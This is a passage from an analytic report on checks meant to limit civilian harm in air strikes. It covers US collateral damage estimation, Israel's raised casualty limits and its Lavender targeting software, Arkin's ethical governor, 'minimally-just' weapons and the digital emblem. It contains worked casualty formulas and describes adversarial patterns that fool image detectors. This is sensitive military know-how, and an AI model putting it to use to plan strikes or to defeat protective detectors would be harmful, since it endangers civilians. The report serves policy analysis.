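The analysis stops if nobody has identified the target, but the analyst making the estimate only confirms that someone else has identified it. According to a footnote in the 2015 version of the rules, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so the calculation doesn't cover the most common cause of civilian harm. At Kunduz, even a perfect estimate for an attack on the intelligence headquarters would have left out the patients in the hospital 400 metres away.

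No formula can settle the legal judgment in the fifth question, because the law of war does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A cut-off value helps only with the second half of the question, about who has to decide.

### The radius and the five levels

The main tool is the collateral effects radius, the distance from a weapon's impact within which the risk to civilians is unacceptably high. It accounts for both the warhead's effects and the chance of a miss. If 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90 percent of targets are within 8 metres of their recorded coordinates, the allowance for error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

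The analyst measures this radius outwards from the aimpoint or the edge of the target. If nothing civilian is inside that area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst repeats the process at the next level with a more restricted form of attack.

| Level | What the analyst examines | Restrictions on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One large radius for almost any non-nuclear weapon | None |
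| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Type of weapon |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuze | Weapon and fuze |
| 4 | A particular warhead and the construction of nearby buildings | Weapon, fuze and sometimes direction of approach |
| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | As at earlier levels, and sometimes time of day |

A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open has a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, and the radius ends where blast would cause about 1 percent structural damage to their building. Yet a chart in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military lawyers, marks casualties as "no" at each of the first four levels. Analysts estimate casualties only at level 5,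 so they never compare a strike that passes at level 3 with the casualty cut-off, even if the cut-off is zero.

Planners can reduce the danger in five ways:

- They can delay the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target. This contains the fragments, although the crater throws out debris.
- They can set the bomb to explode in the air, which does less damage to buildings but puts people outdoors at greater risk.
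- They can choose the direction of approach, because most of the lethal effects go forward.
- They can take account of walls or buildings that shield civilians from the blast.
- They can move the aimpoint away from civilians.

This is an advantage over a no-strike list, which can block an attack but cannot make it less harmful. But each restriction makes the mission harder, and enemy defences may prevent a pilot from flying the recommended approach.

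When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode that carries more risk, and want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain.

### A worked estimate

At level 5 the analyst calculates

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

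The casualty factor is either 0.25, for a building that lies only in the outer half of the radius, or 1.0, for a building with any part in the inner half. It is always 1.0 for people outdoors. The analyst repeats the calculation for day, night and special events such as a market, and rounds up.

All the figures in this example are invented. A weapons store stands next to a five-storey apartment building with 12,000 square feet of floor space (about 1,100 square metres). Half of that space is within the radius, all in the radius's outer half, so the affected area is 6,000 square feet and the casualty factor is 0.25. The cut-off is five. The 2009 briefing counts both injured and killed as casualties, but for simplicity the example treats every casualty as a death.

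| | Day | Night |
|---|---:|---:|
| People per 1,000 square feet | 2 | 5 |
| People in the affected area | 12 | 30 |
| Expected deaths | 3 | 8 |
| Result with a cut-off of five | Low | High |

The overall result is low, with the restriction "Day attack only". If twice as many people lived in the building, the estimate would rise to six deaths by day and 15 by night, both above the cut-off, and the result would be high. Under the 2015 rules, the strike would then need approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

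If the extra families moved in last week and the analyst still uses the old density, the result remains "Day attack only". The software's comparison is correct, but the strike is likely to kill six people instead of three, and the check has missed a veto.

The casualty factor can also change the result abruptly. If one corner of the building falls within the inner half of the radius, the factor becomes 1.0 for the whole affected area, and the daytime estimate jumps from 3 to 12. Moving the aimpoint by a metre could therefore decide whether the strike goes ahead, although it would hardly change the danger to the residents.

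### What the method does not predict

The density figures come from tables for each country and type of building. Commands can replace them with better information, such as surveillance showing when people come and go. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, told the trade publication Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also list several dangers that the method leaves out:

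- weapons that malfunction, and crews who depart from the planned delivery;
- passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as people in cars or walking down the street;
- secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off hidden ammunition.

They require no estimate for guns that tanks and other ground forces fire directly at a target, or for guns and rockets of up to 105 mm that aircraft fire the same way. The exemption covers the 40 mm and 105 mm guns on the type of gunship that attacked the Kunduz hospital.

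An American strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 combined several of these gaps. An aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building, and the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days and that earlier observation had suggested few civilians were present. Planners made no informal estimate just before the strike because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The general who approved the strike did not know about the people inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused had he known. A cut-off of zero would not have stopped the strike, because nobody had produced an estimate to compare with it and the attack could go ahead without one.

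### The rise and removal of the American cut-off

American commanders first adopted fixed limits on expected civilian casualties partly to stop lawyers from blocking strikes. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer blocked the shot because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him. A few months later, according to Gersten, Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four possible civilians, the commander could fire and the lawyer could not block the strike.

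The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under President Obama it was zero for most targets until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target's importance. Gersten gives a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander.

An officer could ask a superior to raise even a limit of zero, so the limit was not a hard veto. When Gersten was a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The rule may still have prevented some strikes, since officers could have held back requests they expected Austin to refuse, but nobody has counted such cases.

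The Joint Chiefs of Staff never meant the collateral-damage estimate to be a veto. Their 2015 text states that the estimate should not be the "sole justification" for delaying an attack on a lawful target. In 2018 the Pentagon removed cut-off values from the method. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it "did not find them to be either effective or useful".

Several former officers and civilian-harm specialists argued about that decision in the same article:

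- Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign begins.
- Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm, and that air forces needed such checks because they were so far removed from the people below.
- David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero went well beyond the law and gave groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.
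- Gersten thought a fixed number could not account for the confusion and speed of war, which commanders train for years to handle.
- Garlasco saw little use in a limit if nobody checked the predictions against actual deaths.

Woods's claim is plausible, but commanders may set low limits in campaigns that are less dangerous for civilians anyway, which would make the limits look more effective than they are. Deptula is right that wrongful vetoes can lead to civilian deaths, although it is very hard to tell how many people died because a particular strike did not happen.

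Garlasco's complaint is the best supported. According to Defense Daily, a 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis of the research group CNA found that the military had never calibrated its formal estimates with real-world data. Lewis saw a systematic problem with strikes on buildings that killed civilians nobody had expected. The Pentagon replied that it was generally not practical to measure how much one software tool reduced casualties. That does not answer Lewis's question of whether the predictions were accurate, which the military could check by investigating a sample of strikes.

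Poor calibration justifies improving the estimates but is a weak reason to drop the limit. Without a limit, the commander still receives the same unreliable estimate and has no fixed point at which to stop or call a superior. Automating the calculation, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots, would not make the estimate more reliable.

The military still teaches the rest of the method. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version E of the Joint Chiefs' instruction, dated 31 July 2024, so version D is no longer the latest. In the five-day course, students learn all five levels and practise with a casualty worksheet. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material.

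The syllabus does not mention a cut-off value. A commander could still set one in the classified rules for a particular operation, but the Pentagon does not appear to have restored the cut-off to the general method. There is also no public explanation of what now separates a low result from a high one at level 5. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the number of expected casualties can still cause an American strike to fail this check.

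### How Israel's limits changed

Israel had numerical limits before the Gaza war and raised them when it began. A New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024 drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to select or vet targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises its main finding that, immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military allowed mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. Officers could now attack ordinary fighters at home with their families and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside.

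Abraham (2024) had earlier reported similar numbers in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with targeting software during the war. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member. The Jerusalem Post also gives the limits that the Times reported for earlier periods.

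| Period and target | Civilian deaths that officers could risk | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| Before October 2023, low-ranking fighters | 0 | Abraham |
| Before October 2023, some other strikes | 5, rarely 10 | The Jerusalem Post, citing the Times |
| From 7 October 2023, many kinds of target | 20 | Reuters, citing the Times |
| First weeks of the war, junior fighters | 15 or 20 | Abraham |
| Several strikes on senior commanders | more than 100 | Abraham |

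The two investigations may share some sources, but the Times had many more and reached almost the same figure. The military also acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, according to a wire report in the Australian newspaper Country News. It said its forces had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law". A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake.

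The IDF denies applying a standard allowance of deaths to a whole class of targets. It told the Guardian that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target, and that it does not attack when the harm would be excessive. A ceiling of 20 deaths is compatible with such a procedure if officers often refuse strikes well below it, but if they approve almost every strike under the ceiling, the number has in practice replaced individual judgment. The IDF has not published the refusal rates that could show which is happening.

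The Times used Airwars's record of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to the Airwars page *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. JTA, a Jewish news agency, describes one strike from the investigation that killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group smaller than Hamas, and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. These cases show that large losses were common, but a death toll does not show what the officers expected before the strike.

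### Lavender and the Gospel

The higher limits applied to many more potential targets because software was now helping to find them. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to buildings and other objects that an armed group may be using, while Lavender identifies people. According to Abraham, Lavender learned the characteristics of known fighters, such as their communication patterns, and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

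About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat the results almost as orders. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each selection, checking only that the target was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were not fighters.

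The true number could well have been higher. B. said that on days without enough targets, staff lowered the score needed for an attack, and the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Testing a sample at one threshold does not show how accurate the system is at a lower one, where the evidence against each person is weaker.

The Israeli military denies that it used the software in this way. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that someone's presence in it cannot be the only basis for an attack. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military says the same of the Gospel's suggestions. It told The Washington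 Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the work more accurate.

The two accounts of the technology may be closer than they sound. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris, interprets the military's description to mean that the system automatically fills a display with people who match preset criteria. That would be a form of classification, even if the military calls the system a database.

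The two accounts conflict over what officers did with the results. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what they did under pressure to find more targets. Written procedures are poor evidence that busy staff followed them, but testimony from six anonymous officers cannot show how every unit behaved. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

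B. said that once he had confirmed that the target was a man, he had permission to bomb, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". If the officers' account is right, identity was checked so little that the limit on civilian deaths, which the army had just raised, was the main rule left that could stop an attack.

The check also could not correct Lavender's mistakes, because a wrongly marked man's death would count as a military gain in the estimate. A strike on him could kill his whole family, stay under the limit and have no military value.

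The choice of bomb increased the risk to civilians. One officer told Abraham that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply, though unguided bombs could bring down a whole building on its occupants. The third question in the American method is whether another weapon would spare civilians, and these officers apparently decided it by cost. The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that its aircraft calculate the release point to drop them precisely, and that most of its munitions were guided. Even if most were guided, the army could still have used unguided bombs mainly on the homes of junior fighters.

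### Counting the people in a house

The officers' estimates depended on knowing who was at home. Abraham's sources said automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, and Fortune (2024) repeats their claim that this happened often. The Times reached a similar conclusion, describing a "crude statistical model" for assessing the risk to civilians, as quoted by Nukta, a Pakistani news site. The IDF says it uses various methods and intelligence to make the most accurate assessment possible in the circumstances, but neither side has published an error rate.

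War makes this kind of counting especially hard. Suppose two displaced families move into a house that normally holds eight people, bringing the total to 24. If software still counts eight, a strike expected to kill everyone inside passes a limit of 20 that the correct count would have exceeded.

Even software that is right on average will let through too many strikes of this kind. Suppose 90 houses each contain 24 civilians, and the software counts 12 people in 30 of the houses, 24 in another 30 and 36 in the rest. Its average is exactly right, but with a limit of 20, only strikes on the 30 houses with a count of 12 would be approved. Each would kill twice as many people as expected. Underestimates tend to put strikes under the limit, so they make up a disproportionate share of the counts for approved strikes. Planners could detect the problem by comparing predictions with deaths, then add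 a safety margin to each count.

Timing is another source of error. The army used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to alert it when a marked man had entered his family's home. Abraham's sources said that the bomb sometimes fell after he had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there. The estimate of civilian deaths might then be correct even though the strike could no longer achieve the expected military gain.

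### An exact comparison with a movable limit

The invented apartment building shows how much depends on the limit. The original estimate was three deaths by day and eight by night, and doubling the occupancy raised it to six and 15. The attacks allowed under different cut-offs are:

| Cut-off | Original occupancy | Double occupancy |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | Day only | None |
| 10 | Day or night | Day only |
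| 20 | Day or night | Day or night |

With a cut-off of five, the correct occupancy figure determines whether the attack can go ahead. With a cut-off of 20, doubling the occupancy makes no difference, and the check would block a night attack only if the building had at least about 2.7 times as many residents as planners assumed. Raising the limit, even with the same formula and software, therefore permits more deaths and makes it less likely that better information will stop a strike.

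A limit on each strike does not restrict the total either. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a +972 commentary that calls the war a genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the army could approve each attack individually while the attacks together killed on an enormous scale. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. A limit of 15 civilian deaths for each of the 37,000 people marked by Lavender would have permitted 555,000 deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The actual toll was far lower, with more than 72,000 people killed by February 2026 according to Gaza's Health Ministry, but not because of the limit on each strike. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

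A separate limit on expected deaths per day or week would address the total. It would also force commanders to choose which strikes mattered most, since approving one would leave less room for others. But it would have the same weakness as the per-strike limit if the same leaders could raise it.

A cut-off can be a hard veto for the officer planning an attack, if the software refuses to proceed and only somebody else can change the number, but it is a policy choice for the leaders who set it. A government could require approval from outside the military for any increase, or a waiting period before it took effect. Both would slow down an army that had good reason to change its rules after a surprise attack. Civilian approval might not have restrained the Israeli army in October 2023. According to an Israeli newspaper account cited by Ben Daniel, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet two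 days into the war that he did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets."

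## Software designed to refuse an attack

A limit on civilian deaths stops a strike only if a person or a program refuses when the estimated deaths exceed it. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a program to refuse such strikes, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Later designs give software a narrower task, such as spotting a red cross on a roof or checking a signed electronic message from a hospital's server.

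### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin called his program the "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that controls an armed robot and the hardware that moves and fires. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor either passes it on or blocks it and reports which rule applied, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan. According to the abstract reprinted in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, Arkin also wanted designers to build ethical constraints into the control software from the start. That should leave the governor fewer proposals to block.

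Each rule is a written entry with a source, a plain-language description and a logical condition. One of them prohibits an attack if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor works through a proposed attack in a fixed order:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
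3. It tests every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies.
4. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule in the mission's orders that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It estimates the collateral damage and blocks the attack if it cannot find an acceptable way to carry it out.

The fourth step makes holding fire the default, whereas the third lets an attack proceed unless some statement triggers a prohibition. If the robot's map leaves out a hospital and its sensors do not recognise it, the governor will not block the attack at the third step on the hospital's account.

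The collateral-damage estimator can change an attack as well as refuse it. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries each release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least predicted harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it moves to the next weapon. In the prototype, importance ran from 1, which justified no collateral damage, to 5, which justified even a high level. Whoever rated the targets could therefore remove the limit, much as a commander can by raising a casualty cut-off.

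Arkin's design protected rules based on the laws of war more strongly than the mission's own rules. Changing the laws-of-war rules required "two-key permission", so no single person could do it. But every rule also had an on-off setting that could record an operator's override, so the strength of the veto depends on the restrictions on who may use that setting.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin and two colleagues tested the prototype on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

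In one mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside an approved attack zone. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other mission, the orders required attacks on convoys, and an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both. The rules allowed this attack even though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

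The estimator might have found an option that put the taxi at less risk. As published, it stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so it would not have tried the Hellfires. In the team's invented figures, one Hellfire had a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians within 20 feet. The bomb had a 90 percent chance and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. Four Hellfires together would have had a 59 percent chance of destroying the convoy, if their results were independent.

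These missions tested whether the logic gives the right answer from correct facts, which the simulator supplied, including the locations of the cemetery and the hospital. Given a wrong fact, such as the military code on the Minab school, and orders that required attacks on naval buildings, the governor would have approved a strike. Arkin's team called it a major assumption that robots would eventually tell fighters from civilians reliably in real combat. The program also had instructions to hold fire on enemies who surrendered or were wounded and to ask friendly forces to take them prisoner, but neither published mission used these instructions.

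### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a much simpler design. Only people can choose the target, and software in the weapon looks for protected symbols, protected places and signs of surrender. If it detects one that the targeting staff did not expect, the weapon abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction. Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just" AI. They call Arkin's governor "maximally-just" because it is meant to reason about everything that the law and the orders permit.

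Galliott and Scholz argue that a system with more to interpret has more ways to make a fatal mistake, and that a small, expendable weapon may not have the computing power to do the interpreting. They also worry that officers who leave hard moral decisions to a machine will get worse at making them. But a lawyer can read Arkin's rules, whereas the best software for recognising a symbol is a neural network, which they themselves complain is hard to question or explain.

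The better argument for their design is that if a minimally-just weapon fails to recognize someone it should spare, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software. According to *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics of autonomous weapons say that machines miss the subtle cues that distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or from someone trying to surrender. A robot that picks its own targets and misses such a cue may kill somebody whom no person had decided to attack. The refusal software makes things worse only if staff check their targets less carefully because they trust it.

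A search of the no-strike list can find a hospital in the dark or through cloud, but only if somebody has entered it. A detector learns from labelled images to recognise a red cross. It scores each new image, and the weapon turns away if the score passes a threshold. The detector can catch a new clinic that isn't on the list, and it does not share the list's mistakes. But its score may change with the light, the angle or a layer of dust, and testers can only estimate how often it will be wrong.

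A detector can also react to events after launch. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. A camera in the bomb might have prevented that, but a database of buildings could not. A missile flying at 250 metres a second that first detects a red cross from a kilometre away has only four seconds to turn, and its designers must choose in advance a safe place for it to come down.

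### Deception and missed symbols

One objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their own buildings. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that an army could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also limit the veto to symbols that the targeting staff did not expect. If the staff have already established that a red cross on an arms depot is false, they can set the weapon to ignore it.

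This keeps a painted symbol from protecting a depot forever, but it also creates a way around the check. If the officer who wants the strike can declare every symbol in the area "expected", the weapon will never refuse, so someone else would have to approve each exception. The weapon's log, which Galliott and Scholz also propose, would help investigators only if it recorded those exceptions too.

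An enemy might also blind or jam the detector. Galliott and Scholz argue that a weapon under attack does not need the check, because a protected site would not attack an incoming weapon. That does not follow if a clinic stands next to the target, since soldiers who jam a missile to save their own truck may also stop it from recognising the clinic.

A third objection is that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. In one experiment, researchers put patterns resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a classifier labeled all of them as 45 mph speed limit signs. When other researchers showed the altered signs to a detector, it identified every one correctly. A classifier labels a cropped picture, whereas a detector has to find the object in a whole scene, as a weapon would. Galliott and Scholz conclude that fooling a detector from every angle and distance would be difficult, though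 they call for more research. However, the patterns had been designed to fool a classifier, so the result is little evidence about patterns designed to fool a detector. Researchers have since made patterns that do fool detectors.

Darkness is probably a bigger problem than trickery. A detector using the same camera as the drone that attacked the World Central Kitchen convoy would also have missed the logos on the cars' roofs in the dark. As far as is known, the Minab school had no protective emblem, so a detector could have saved it only by recognising a school from its sports field and painted walls, which is much harder than recognising a red cross.

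### The digital emblem

A protected site could also identify itself electronically. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, is developing a "digital emblem" meant to stop cyberattacks on hospitals and aid organisations. The emblem marks their computers, networks and data, but not their buildings.

According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC began work with research institutions in 2020 and, after nearly four years of consultations, chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). The emblem is a cryptographically signed statement that a particular system has legal protection. Before attacking a protected server, military hackers would look up its domain name, find the emblem and check the signature. If they respect the law, they would then leave the server alone.

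Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, set out what the technology must do. Their draft is for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Three of the requirements matter most here:

- **Hackers must be able to check for an emblem without being noticed.** If the check were visible, a hospital could use it as an alarm, and so could anyone who had obtained an emblem dishonestly. Attackers would then stop checking.
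- **An authority competent under international law must have approved the user.** No central body controls the emblems, so each state can authorise its own medical services.
- **The owner must be able to remove the emblem.** Some attackers look for hospitals, and an emblem would help to find them.

The drawback of keeping the check secret is that a hospital can prove after an attack that its emblem was available at the time, but only the attacker could prove that the emblem was read.

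A valid signature also does not prove that the system behind it belongs to a hospital. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes how a dishonest user could copy an emblem file to other devices or send military traffic through a protected computer. It proposes replacing the file with a proof that the device generates anew each time, which is harder to copy.

The digital emblem has gained political support but has no legal force yet. In October 2024, the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement encouraged the ICRC to continue working on it. The IETF's working group started in July 2025, according to D'Cunha and Vignati's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026). The IETF had planned a November 2025 last call for comments on the requirements, but they were still a working draft in June 2026. The group must finish them before it moves on to the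 architecture and then the protocol. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a technical report due in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

In Geneva on 9 July 2026, the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem that it had developed with the university ETH Zurich. The ICRC's director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said that no recognised digital emblem existed yet (La Télé, *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique*, 2026). Several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype, but testing and refining it will take several more years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. States would then have to amend an annex to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions or negotiate a new protocol. In November the ICRC was still promoting the project, at an internet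 conference in China (ICRC, *The Digital Emblem*, 2026).

### From servers to buildings

Electronic signs on physical objects have a precedent. By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem alone was no longer enough, and the 1977 protocol added light and radio signals. Medical aircraft can show a flashing blue light at night, when nobody can see the red cross on the fuselage.

The digital emblem does not extend easily to buildings. The IETF's current rules require every emblem to identify its asset by an internet domain name, which a bomber crew cannot get from looking at a roof. Fainchtein and colleagues mention attaching a short-range chip like those in contactless bank cards. That could help at a checkpoint, but an aircraft would be too far away to read it.

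*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes an emblem for medical units and wounded soldiers that a drone's sensors could read at several wavelengths. It also identifies a problem with trust. Anyone can photograph a false red cross on a building, but a drone may spare a target because of an emblem without its operators ever finding out. If an army cannot discover and punish misuse, it has little reason to honour the emblem. The drone should therefore report each refusal to attack as soon as it has a connection.

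Another approach is to publish the locations of protected sites and convoys. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes the Whiteflag protocol, which sends standard messages over a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. The messages can mark hospitals, schools and cultural sites, or report a convoy's position along its route. An army could load them into its no-strike checks, so the protected side would in effect maintain its own no-strike list. This arrangement would have suited the World Central Kitchen convoy.

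That would help with stale records, because a school's staff know that it is a school. But somebody would have to publish the entry, and the attacker would have to believe it. For the Minab school, the natural publisher was the Iranian government. American planners would have had good reason to check its claims, but a message from Tehran that a building was a school should at least have made them look at a recent picture. Under current law the school could not have used the red cross emblem, which is reserved for medical services and the Red Cross movement. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that states could define a separate digital emblem for schools.

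### Looking for changes in satellite images

Software can also search for signs that a building's use has changed, without help from the people inside. In automated change detection, a program lines up two images of the same place, corrects for differences in light and viewing angle, and marks what has changed. A model trained on examples can ignore shadows and seasonal changes and report new walls, roads or vehicles.

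Armies need some automation here. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would take 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites. Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up. Checking only the sites on a target list is much less work.

Maven already uses change detection to find new targets. Its models can register a build-up of equipment that may mean a new military base, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The same technique could also detect signs that an old target has become civilian, such as a playground or a new gate onto the street.

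The result depends on which earlier image the program uses. At Minab, the fence between the school and the base was up by 2016, so a program that compared images from 2025 and 2026 would probably have found nothing important. It would have needed an image that showed the building inside the base, such as one from 2013. Each target record should therefore keep the image an analyst used to label the target as military, and the program should compare new images with that one.

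A school can move into an old barracks without changing the outside, and a barracks can get a new wall and still be a barracks, so the program can only flag sites for an analyst to check.

### Holds that a model can add but not lift

These detectors make too many mistakes to decide what is protected, but they can still be useful under a one-way rule:

- A model may place a temporary hold on any proposed target. The hold blocks the attack until an analyst has reviewed the site.
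- Only an analyst outside the team planning the strike may lift the hold, and must attach recent evidence of what the site is used for.
- If nobody reviews the hold in time, it passes to a more senior reviewer. It does not lapse.
- If the model finds nothing, nothing changes. It cannot remove a no-strike entry, replace another check or mark a site as clear.

The last point guards against a mistake reported at Central Command, where some staff apparently expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence by itself. A screen displaying "no school detected" would encourage the same mistake.

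The rule will wrongly hold some valid targets. Suppose a staff proposes 1,010 buildings as targets, and 10 of them are schools or clinics miscoded as military. The model's threshold determines how many buildings it holds. Each review takes two hours, and ten analysts work 12 hours a day.

| Threshold | Schools and clinics held | Military buildings held | Time to review all holds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
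| High | 5 of 10 | 10 of 1,000 | 3 hours |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 50 of 1,000 | 1 day |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 200 of 1,000 | 3½ days |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches three more protected sites but adds 40 wrongful holds. Lowering it from medium to low catches only one more site and adds another 150 wrongful holds. The medium threshold seems like a good compromise for fixed buildings. The rule would suit moving targets only if a reviewer could answer within minutes.

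At the medium threshold, 50 of the 58 holds are wrong. Analysts who see mostly false alarms will start to lift holds without looking closely. Supervisors could test for this by adding images of known schools to the queue and counting how many of those holds analysts lift. An enemy could also cause wrongful holds by painting sports fields on its bases, but as long as the analysts could keep up, this would only delay an attack.

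Forbidding the model to lift holds and no-strike entries can delay attacks on former hospitals that are now arms depots, but it keeps the model's mistakes from exposing working hospitals to attack. Suppose a no-strike list contains 2,000 hospitals, 40 of which have become military sites, and a model judges 99 percent of the entries correctly. It would open about 60 sites to attack, a third of them working hospitals. If it instead sent all 60 to an analyst, the army could still attack the military sites a little later.

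### Block or warning in fielded software

Public documents do not settle whether the targeting software now in use blocks an attack on a no-strike site or only warns about it. Palantir's product sheet *Target Workbench* (2023) describes "warnings or alerts" about matters such as the age of intelligence. It says the software can connect to the no-strike list to give users a complete picture of a target's surroundings. Customers can also require extra approvals for sensitive targets. Such a requirement could work as a hard veto if the approval had to come from outside the strike team, but the sheet does not say that a match on the no-strike list automatically blocks a strike.

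Operators must run the search in Palantir's newer collateral concern check, the company's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025, but the article does not explain what happens after a match. The software can also include AI detections of civilians near a target, which users may confirm or reject. Under the one-way rule, a user who wanted the strike could not reject a detection on their own.

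Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, which informs users but does not establish whether the software would block a strike on those sites. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike do not settle this either, because they concerned old intelligence. Palantir told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that its military customers are responsible for how they use the technology, so whether the software blocks such strikes may differ from one command to another.

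The technical difference between allowing an attack and refusing it can be as small as a setting. SimCentric's software for practising air and artillery strikes lets the user choose whether the program allows the shot, refuses it or asks for confirmation when an instructor tries to fire into a no-fire zone. If the instructor fires anyway, the program can bookmark the violation in the recording of the exercise. Investigators could use a similar record in real targeting software to see who had dismissed a match, and when.

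## How much harm the checks prevent

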